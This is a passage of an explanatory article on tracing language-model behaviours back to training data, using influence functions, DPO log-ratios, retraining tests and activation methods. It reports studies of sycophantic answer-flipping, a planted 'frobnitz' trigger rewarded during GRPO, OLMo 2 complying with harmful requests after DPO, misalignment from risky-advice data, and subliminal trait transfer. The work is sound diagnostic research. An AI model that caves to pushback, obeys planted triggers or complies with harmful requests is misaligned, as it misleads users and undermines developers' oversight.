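Pairs that the language model still ranks wrongly have the most effect. If the implied reward is 2 higher for the rejected answer, the pair gets a weight of 0.88 in the gradient, but if it is 2 higher for the chosen answer, the weight is 0.12. A method that uses only the finished model could therefore miss a pair that had a large effect earlier in tuning, as it could with facts learned early in pretraining.

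### Comparing log-probabilities before and after tuning

The simplest way to measure what tuning did is to calculate the log-probability of the same answer before and after it. This difference, $d(y)$ in the formula above, is the answer's log-ratio. In DPO, the reward gap between two answers equals $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios. Suppose answer A defends rent caps, answer B opposes them, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

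| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −15 | −12 | +3 |
| Answer B | −14 | −15 | −1 |

$$0.1\times\bigl[3-(-1)\bigr]=0.4$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.4 means that annotators would prefer A about 60% of the time, but tuning took A from about a third as likely as B to about 20 times as likely. With a small $\beta$, tuning can turn a mild preference among annotators into a strong one in the language model, so an assistant may nearly always favour rent caps even if its annotators favoured them only a little more often than not.

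To compare how tuning affected two fixed answers, a researcher needs the log-probabilities of both from the checkpoints just before and just after tuning, and the value of $\beta$. Without $\beta$, the comparison still shows which answer tuning favoured. The researcher doesn't need gradients or the preference data.

The reward reading doesn't hold if other training took place between the two checkpoints. For example, Bladon and Bent compared Qwen 2.5 before and after all of post-training, so multiplying the shift they found by $\beta$ would not give a preference-tuning reward. The reading also doesn't hold if tuning stopped short of its optimum, because the 0.4 then describes what the model had learned by that point, which may differ from the gap that best fits the annotators' choices.

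Comparing checkpoints from every training stage helps to identify which stage caused a change. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested four models with up to 7 billion weights before tuning, after fine-tuning on the chosen answers from a preference dataset, and after preference tuning on the pairs. The share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. Most of the rise came from fine-tuning, so the preference dataset contributed mainly as text to imitate.

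### Finding the judgments that shaped a reward model

Log-ratios show which answers tuning favoured, but not which preference pairs were responsible. For a reward model, a researcher can estimate each pair's effect with the usual influence formula by replacing the loss on text with the loss on preference pairs. The query is a small validation set of pairs with trusted labels. A training pair is suspect if giving it more weight would raise the loss on that set.

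Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness judgments. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. The chosen answers in each validation set were helpful without the fault being tested.

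Influence scores identified the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, such as measuring a pair's distance from the validation examples, reached about 0.6. The researchers also asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the length flips and 14.8% more of the sycophancy flips than GPT-4o did.

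Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original dataset, without flipping any labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They considered 38 of the suspect labels correct, so a high score is a reason to inspect a pair but doesn't prove that its label is wrong.

For the rent question, a researcher could write validation pairs in which a balanced answer beats a one-sided one, then look for training pairs that work against that preference. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough in Min and colleagues' tests, but they had to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.620. The computation is manageable, taking about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, but it requires the reward model's weights and the preference data, which companies with closed models do not normally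 release.

Detecting bad labels is easier than showing that they affect the model's performance. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a Llama-3.2-1B reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, then retrained it without the pairs that had the most harmful influence scores. Removing 10% of the data raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

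The baselines were random removal and gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian. Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal on harmful pairs, but it beat influence functions on helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs that it ranked as most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked highest left accuracy at about 56%.

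### When the cause is in a few pairs, and when it is everywhere

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so researchers can look for the pairs behind a behaviour of the language model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The fine-tuned model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor, but after DPO it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

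The researchers used activations to find the responsible pairs. They took prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently, ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences pointed in the same direction.

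In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused. Repeating DPO without the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out those from the four most problematic models reduced the behaviour by 84%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having a language model judge them. Those two methods did better when only a few pairs were removed, but worse overall.

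The same approach failed on sycophancy in Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly, then pushed back with replies such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-weight model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Removing the 60,000 preference pairs that the activation method ranked highest did not reduce how often the model gave up its correct answer.

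Nothing in the text of the pairs explained the increase. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Chosen answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.93% versus 6.41%).

The explanation was which model had written each answer. In about half of the dataset, a large Qwen model had written every chosen answer and a small one every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 further training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two source models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the resulting sycophancy.

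The reversal is strong evidence that the contrast between the source models caused the behaviour, at least in models of this size. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase. The effect was also spread so thinly across the dataset that about 75,000 pairs were enough to produce all of it, so more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without changing the effect.

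A slant on rent could arise the same way, from the general leanings of the model that wrote the chosen answers, even if no pair mentioned housing. A list of the most influential pairs would then be misleading, and a record of which model wrote each answer would be more useful than the pairs themselves.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to trace

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. Suppose an early update makes the model slightly more likely to defend rent caps. In the next round, more of its sampled answers defend them, so the reward model scores more answers of that kind, and these scores shape the following update. The influence formula can't account for the early update's effect on later training data because it assumes that everything else in the dataset stays fixed.

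Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *A Snapshot of Influence* by examining one round at a time. Within a round, the model has already written its answers, so they form a fixed dataset. The method compares each answer's gradient with the gradient of a target, such as an estimate of the reward the model will earn.

Hu and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo, an old language model with 2.7 billion weights, while training it to write less toxic text. In each round they dropped the answers with negative scores, about half of the total. The model overtook one trained the standard way in less than half as many rounds, and the total running time fell to about a quarter. However, they acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, since they don't estimate how the finished model would differ if an answer had been missing.

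*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing one training sample through all the later updates. It separates the optimisation effect, which is the change in the weights if later samples stayed the same, from the sampling effect, which comes from the model generating different samples. Accounting for later updates can reverse a result, as in a simulated moon landing where some samples looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run.

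Liu, Tang and colleagues checked the estimates by removing groups of samples from the training of two simulated walking robots and training again. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.192 for one robot and 0.218 for the other, which is weak but higher than TracIn's 0.055 and 0.138. Leaving out the sampling effect hardly changed the correlations, which suggests that the feedback through later samples is small. But the test covered only two rounds of training, so the feedback had little time to build up, and they say it could matter more in other settings.

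They also repeated the GPT-Neo experiment, and filtering with their scores made training more than three times as fast as with the standard method. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) similarly uses approximate attribution to filter the answers a language model learns from. Faster training shows that the discarded answers were unhelpful on the whole, but it doesn't show that the scores can identify which answers taught the model a particular behaviour.

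Nautiyal (2026) tested this directly in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* by planting a behaviour with a known cause. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. A short round of fine-tuning first introduced an association between "frobnitz" in a prompt and the nonsense word "QZXBT" in the answer. Early in GRPO training, the model then earned extra reward for some answers that contained "QZXBT". It learned to write the word when a prompt contained "frobnitz", but the rate on test prompts ranged from 40% to 100% across three training runs. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect.

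Attribution methods then had to find the rewarded answers. The table gives the share of their top-ranked answers that were correct in each run:

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Comparison with gradient size, which contains no information about the behaviour, undermines the methods' apparent success. GRPO learns only from groups of answers whose rewards differ, and the planted bonus created such differences. Large gradients therefore marked the training steps where the bonus applied. Among those early steps, every method was within about three percentage points of chance.

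Scoring individual answers was no more reliable. After Nautiyal corrected for how fluent each answer was, the AUROC for the three runs was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629. New answers from the model that had scored 0.624 gave 0.526, so a result can disappear on resampling even when the model stays the same. The experiment covered only one small model and one artificial behaviour, but the behaviour had a concentrated cause, which should be easier to find than the cause of a political slant.

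Even a perfect method of this kind would trace an output only to answers the model itself had written. To trace it back to the annotators' choices, a researcher would also have to find which preference pairs made the reward model score those answers highly.

### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

Companies can sometimes trace a model's habit more easily, because they keep its training scores. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in harmless metaphors. Answers in its optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

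OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model's use of these words grew by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. OpenAI also used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

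This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, although OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained without that reward. A similar check for the rent question would compare the rewards for answers that defend rent caps with the rewards for answers that oppose them. It requires the reward scores and the sampled answers, but no gradients. An outsider could have noticed the link to the Nerdy personality by changing the personality setting, but might have blamed the system prompt, which was only part of the explanation.

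### What the preference data leaves out

A preference pair records which answer the annotator preferred, but usually not why. An annotator who chose an essay in favour of rent caps may have agreed with it, found it clearer than the alternative, or followed labelling instructions to reward answers that take a definite position. Such an instruction could produce slanted answers on many subjects without mentioning any of them.

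Min and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with simulated labellers who weigh correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Two labellers with different priorities can still choose the same answer, so their priorities can't be inferred from a single label. The labels also don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether an annotator thought both essays on rent were fair or both were badly slanted.

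When a language model judges the answers, its instructions matter just as much. GPT-4.1 chose the winners in nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and a different prompt might have changed its choices. To find out whether an instruction caused the slant on rent, the developer would have to have the model judge the same answers without that instruction, then repeat the tuning.

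## Testing attribution against retraining

An attribution score predicts how a model's answers would change if it were trained on different data. The direct way to test that prediction is to alter the data, retrain the model and compare its answers. Reading a highly ranked article can't confirm the prediction, even if the article looks relevant.

### Three retraining tests

Leave-one-out retraining removes one example, trains a new model on the rest and compares it with the original model. This method follows the definition of influence most closely but requires a separate training run for every example.

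The linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks many examples with fewer runs. The researcher draws $n$ random subsets of the training data, trains a model without each one, and records how the loss on a chosen answer changes. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes, which without ties equals

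$$\text{LDS}=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between subset $i$'s rank in the predictions and its rank in the results. Suppose a method ranks the effects of five subsets as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and retraining gives 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the LDS is $1-24/120=0.8$.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative score means the order tended to be reversed. The score depends only on the order, so a method that overstates every effect a hundredfold can still score 1. Researchers usually average the score over several answers.

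The remaining test removes the examples that a method ranks highest, retrains the model, and compares it with one retrained after removing the same number of random examples. The random baseline is needed because training on less data may change the model whichever examples are removed. This test checks only the top of the ranking, but it comes closest to what a researcher with a list of suspect articles wants to know.

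Nobody can run these tests in full on a leading model. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 model once costs about $2.75 million, so an LDS with 48 subsets would cost about $132 million, and leave-one-out retraining would need billions of runs. Removing the top-ranked data takes fewer runs, but researchers need a new run for each behaviour and each method, plus several more to measure chance variation. Only the developer of a leading model has its data and exact training recipe. The evidence therefore comes from small models, fine-tuning, and short stretches of longer runs.

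### Removing a grammatical pattern from the training data

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on pretraining by first establishing which training text had taught a model something. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text. For each target, such as a grammatical pattern, they trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that showed it.

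They then gave both models pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and checked which sentence each model found more probable. With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, and from 58.7% to 44.5% on a pattern in questions. Guessing would give 50%. The removed sentences had clearly taught the unfiltered model these patterns.

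The results for facts were different. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on the facts that Common Corpus supported, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Removing evidence even helped with some questions. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw could stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic and choose Prague.

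Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution only on items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They scored about 5 million training sentences with three methods: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction). To isolate the pattern, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the incorrect version of an item from its influence on the correct version. For each target, the table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the target data, using the largest models and the best method for that target.

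| Target | Correct and incorrect example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Question patterns | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
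| Facts, Common Corpus | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same kind of pair | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns, probably because the two sentences differ in one word, "himself", which appears only in target sentences. It scored low on facts because the two versions differ only in the name of the country, so BM25 ranks any sentence about France highly, whether or not the sentence mentions Paris.

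Comparing correct and incorrect versions also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because someone has to know which version is right. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, questions and quantifiers, but not for the other two patterns.

Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues mention concurrent work by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns. In that work, removing influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so some indirect evidence does affect what a model learns.

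The misses are harder to excuse for facts, because the test covered only facts that the model had lost after filtering, so the removed sentences did matter. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both halves. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked highly partly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length. However, the filter had also removed some sentences with a single name, and the scoring counted these as misses, which makes the methods look somewhat worse than they were.

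The study used one architecture and one training run for each amount of data, and its filters missed some sentences. The researchers chose patterns to test because they probably depend on particular sentences. A model's leaning toward rent caps may depend on far more varied text, so the 86% is a poor guide to how well the methods would work on that leaning.

### Removing the documents ranked highest

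In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) ran the remove-and-retrain test on behaviours closer to the rent question. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven behaviours, including a politically liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples for each behaviour using EK-FAC, two activation-based methods, and a language model that read the examples.

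Retraining without the top 10% or 25% of examples generally reduced a behavior no more than retraining without random examples, except that the targeted removals did reduce refusal of harmful requests. Removing the top 10% did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings".

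Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could work at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on such advice makes models misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They used each method to remove 6,000 examples and then retrained:

| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
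| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the comparison of activations did, but the model retrained after its removals gave twice as many misaligned answers. The number of suspect documents a method finds can therefore be a misleading measure of how much removing them will change the model. This is a reason to be cautious about recovery scores like those of Sindlinger and colleagues.

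The broad behaviours may have been hard to remove because the fine-tuning examples had not taught them. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the same starting model on coding problems alone, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides. They suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant's character, and any training on assistant-style answers brings them out. If the slant on rent arose this way, removing every fine-tuning example about housing would leave it in place.

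The experiment trained a small set of added weights on about 1% of the available fine-tuning data. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed a basic test of usefulness as an assistant, compared with 98% for the published model, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

### What the score measures when training stops early

Large neural networks don't meet the assumptions behind influence functions, so the scores can differ from the results of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference into five parts.

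Three of these parts arise because the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished weights. Damping, the constant that makes the Hessian invertible, keeps the estimate close to those weights. If training stopped early, continuing it without one example changes the model mainly because it trains for longer. The last two parts are calculation errors, since the formula treats a curved response as a straight line and the software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

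Bae and colleagues found that most of the gap arose because retraining measures something different from what the formula estimates. They also trained networks on the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which they argue is what the formula estimates. The PBRF is the change in a finished model when it fits one example less well but keeps its weights and other predictions nearly the same. The table gives the correlation between influence scores and three measured effects for five small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

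| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation rests on only 20 deleted examples, so the figures for retraining are rough, but they still clearly differ from those in the last column. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. Grosse and colleagues adopted the same interpretation for large language models.

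This reply justifies the calculation, but only some of what a researcher might use it for. A high score for an article means that the present assistant would change if someone adjusted it slightly to fit that article less well, but an assistant trained without the article might still have been no less slanted.

### The same data can produce different models

Even retraining is a noisy standard. Random starting weights and random ordering mean that two runs on the same data give different models. Suppose the log-odds of a verdict for rent caps vary between such runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing one article shifts their average by 0.01. To detect this with 80% power at the 5% level, a researcher would need

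$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.3^2}{0.01^2}\approx14{,}100$$

training runs with the article and as many without it. The scores themselves are also unstable. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK give inconsistent results when the training data arrive in a different random order.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should predict changes in the whole range of models that training could produce, not just in a single model. When they fitted curves to a handful of points, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, which a method that considers only averages would have missed. They found similar examples among handwritten digits, and retraining confirmed the predicted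 changes.

They also prove that influence functions are a limit of methods that follow the training run, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. This helps explain why the formula often works better than its original derivation suggests.

The reply has a drawback for someone studying a deployed model, which is only one of the many models that training could have produced. An article might make a slant more likely across many training runs without being the reason this model has it.

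### The order of the training data

The standard influence formula also doesn't account for the order of the training data. Methods that follow the training run can, but they introduce other errors.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured these errors by repeating training runs exactly, except for leaving one example out of the one update that had included it. They found that existing methods assume a simple form of training called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while developers train almost all modern models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example also affects later updates.

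Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the measured effects. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean the rankings match exactly.

| Model and training | Learning rate | Method that assumes SGD | Method for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
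| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Smaller steps gave better estimates because the formula approximates each step by a straight line. In tests on small image classifiers, estimates were also better for examples near the end of the run, because errors had less time to build up. Documents from early in pretraining would therefore be the hardest to score accurately.

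In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) reached the limit of this approach with MAGIC, which works backward through every training step. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and invented arithmetic. The arithmetic covered single operations and "multiply, then add", and the models were tested on 200 "add, then multiply" problems.

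The calculation failed on a full run of the smaller model. The quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which over 30,518 steps multiplies it by at least $10^{52}$, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth kept the scores within range, but the LDS was 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets each.

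The same method worked very well over short stretches. Lee and colleagues saved checkpoints of the larger model before, during and after it learned the skill, then scored only the 100-step window after each one. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave a score near zero. In the smaller model, extending a window to 400 steps lowered the LDS to −0.08, although that test also used smaller batches.

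Rankings from one training run did not carry over to another. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser and rescored the same passages, the rank correlation was never above 0.09. A developer could trace a stretch of training during which a slant appeared, and check the result by retraining only that stretch, but the list of passages would apply only to that run, not to the next version of the model.

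### When single scores don't add up

A method may correctly give an influence of zero to each of the many pages that state the moon's diameter. Adding up these scores predicts that removing all the pages would also have no effect, but the model would then no longer know the diameter. A group's influence can also be smaller than the sum of its members' influences, for example when two articles teach the same argument and one alone would have had much of the effect.

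Bae and colleagues found that the error from linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more training data. The difference between the results of retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished weights also grew.

Adding scores can still work for small changes. In the short windows of Lee and colleagues' experiment, summed scores put the effects of removing random subsets in almost exactly the right order. Summing failed for whole categories of data. Worked examples of arithmetic had an average score near zero, because passages scored as very helpful offset others scored as very harmful. But when the researchers deleted all of these examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion.

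Lee and colleagues therefore study categories of data instead of single passages. The same categories were common among the extreme scores across runs, even though the ranking of single passages changed. The four arithmetic categories also ranked in the same order on this measure as they did when the researchers deleted each one. With only four categories, an exact match has a 1 in 24 probability of occurring by chance, and the worked examples had the advantage of sharing the test's format.

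For the rent question, a researcher should therefore choose a group in advance, such as opinion pieces in favour of caps, and test the removal of the whole group. Adding up its members' individual scores could badly overstate or understate the group's effect.

### Different methods give different lists

A researcher who can't retrain a model might hope to check attributions by seeing whether several methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion weights on five datasets each, and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents.

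Different kinds of methods agreed weakly, and the correlation between gradient methods and embedding search was negligible. The pattern was similar across all seven models. BM25 often picked up repeated instructions in the prompts, while gradients and embeddings tended to group examples by task structure or answer type.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. Among pairs of different kinds, only those that paired a method based on shared words with one based on embeddings exceeded 65%.

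These figures may overstate agreement. The test fits separately for each answer whether higher scores in one method go with higher or lower scores in the other, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as a perfect prediction. This could explain why gradient similarity predicted influence functions well on this test even though the ordinary correlation between them was negligible.

The disagreement between methods means that a list of influential documents depends heavily on the method used to produce it. Because the study included no retraining, it doesn't show which method is wrong. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose the method whose list supports the claim they want to make. Researchers can guard against this suspicion by naming their method before they see any results.

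### Rewriting influential examples

Rosser and Lee's results could mean that attribution picks the wrong examples, or that removing examples is a weak way to change a model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by changing the same examples in several ways. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, and used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of examples that most encouraged or discouraged a behaviour.

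The main test was whether a model declines to answer when no reliable answer exists. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. The researchers then kept the questions but rewrote the answers, either to decline or to answer anyway. This moved the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models, considerably more than rewriting random examples did.

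The same contrast appeared in OLMo 2 7B's refusal of harmful requests. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher scores mean safer behavior. The unaltered model scored 0.841.

| Change | Examples that encourage refusal | Examples that discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
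| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly encourage refusal should have raised the score, but it fell slightly. Rewriting answers to comply lowered the score a lot even when the examples were chosen at random, so much of the drop came from the new text. Choosing examples by influence lowered it by a further 0.215. On another benchmark, WJB-Harmful, the choice of examples made almost no difference (0.334 against 0.346). Rewriting answers to refuse made the model do worse on a test that penalises refusing harmless requests.

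These results suggest that influence scores can locate examples where changing the content will strongly affect the model. They are not evidence that the original examples caused the original behaviour, because rewriting an example adds new content to the training data. A company might remove its assistant's slant by rewriting a few hundred influential answers about housing and still not know where the slant came from.

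### Judging attribution by its use in pretraining

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it helps developers decide what to train on. Since a ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it, they want researchers to look for the property that makes documents influential, turn it into a rule for choosing data, and test the rule on new data. The rule should then outperform less compute-intensive ways of selecting data when both have the same total computing budget, including the computing used for attribution. They accept that their position fails if such rules don't win that comparison.

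Coalson and colleagues studied toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents scored as most influential on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. High scores had gone to toxic passages, but also to common function words and odd single tokens in harmless text. After correcting for this, the researchers penalised only about 2% of tokens during pretraining, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level in models with up to 1 billion weights.

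The case supports testing an explanation before acting on it, since the first list of documents was nearly useless and a better explanation of the same scores was more useful. The case falls short of the standard that Matlin and colleagues propose, as they acknowledge, because the larger models trained on the same text and nobody compared the method with a simple classifier using the same amount of compute.

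An outside researcher wants to explain an existing model's behaviour, while a developer wants to choose data that will improve a model. Matlin and colleagues distinguish the data that shaped a model from the data that would be useful in future training, and note that evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A method could choose excellent training data and still fail to identify why an existing assistant favours rent caps. Retraining without the suspected data is the more relevant test for explaining that preference, even if it is only possible on a smaller model.

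### Traits that leave no visible trace

All of these tests matter more when reading the documents would reveal nothing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. Cats never appeared in the data, but the student sometimes took on the teacher's preference and named the cat as its favourite animal.

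Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Others have reproduced it in a small Gemma model. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

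*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that student models imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than a broader meaning. This would explain why a trait can pass through unrelated text. Blank and colleagues traced sycophancy to the models behind Olmo 3's preference data, and it also passed through text that showed no sign of it.

Suppose a model that strongly favours rent caps wrote some of the mathematics solutions used to fine-tune the assistant, and the assistant picked up the slant from them. A search for articles about housing would miss these solutions, and so would a language model asked to pick out slanted text. An influence function might rank them highly, because it uses gradients rather than the text's subject. But a researcher who found a page of algebra at the top of the list would probably dismiss it as noise, since many irrelevant-looking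 results are noise.

To tell the difference, the developer could have another model solve the same problems, repeat the fine-tuning on the new solutions, and ask the assistant about rent caps again. As with Olmo 3's preference pairs, this requires a record of which model wrote each example.

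## What can be inferred without the weights or the training data

Retraining tests need the training data, and most of the attribution methods they check also need the model's weights. Outsiders who study a commercial assistant usually have neither, so they must work with substitutes, such as a similar model they train themselves.

### Attribution on a proxy model

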